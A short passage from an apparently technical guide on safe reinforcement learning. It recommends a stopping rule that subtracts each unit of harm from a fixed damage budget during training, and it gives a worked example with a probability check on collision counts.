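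4. **Fix a stopping rule in advance.** Because a limit on expected cost restricts only an average, as Vignola and colleagues note, someone has to count the actual harm. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) does this within an episode by subtracting each unit of damage from a remaining budget, and the same rule can cover a whole run. Training should stop while the budget can still absorb the worst violation that is likely. If that is a broken gripper at 100 units, a budget of 500 means stopping at 400. An earlier check can show that the estimate was wrong. The filtered learner should have about one collision in its first 10,000 steps. If collisions are independent, five or more would have a probability of about 0.4%, so the designer should pause the run and inspect the filter.
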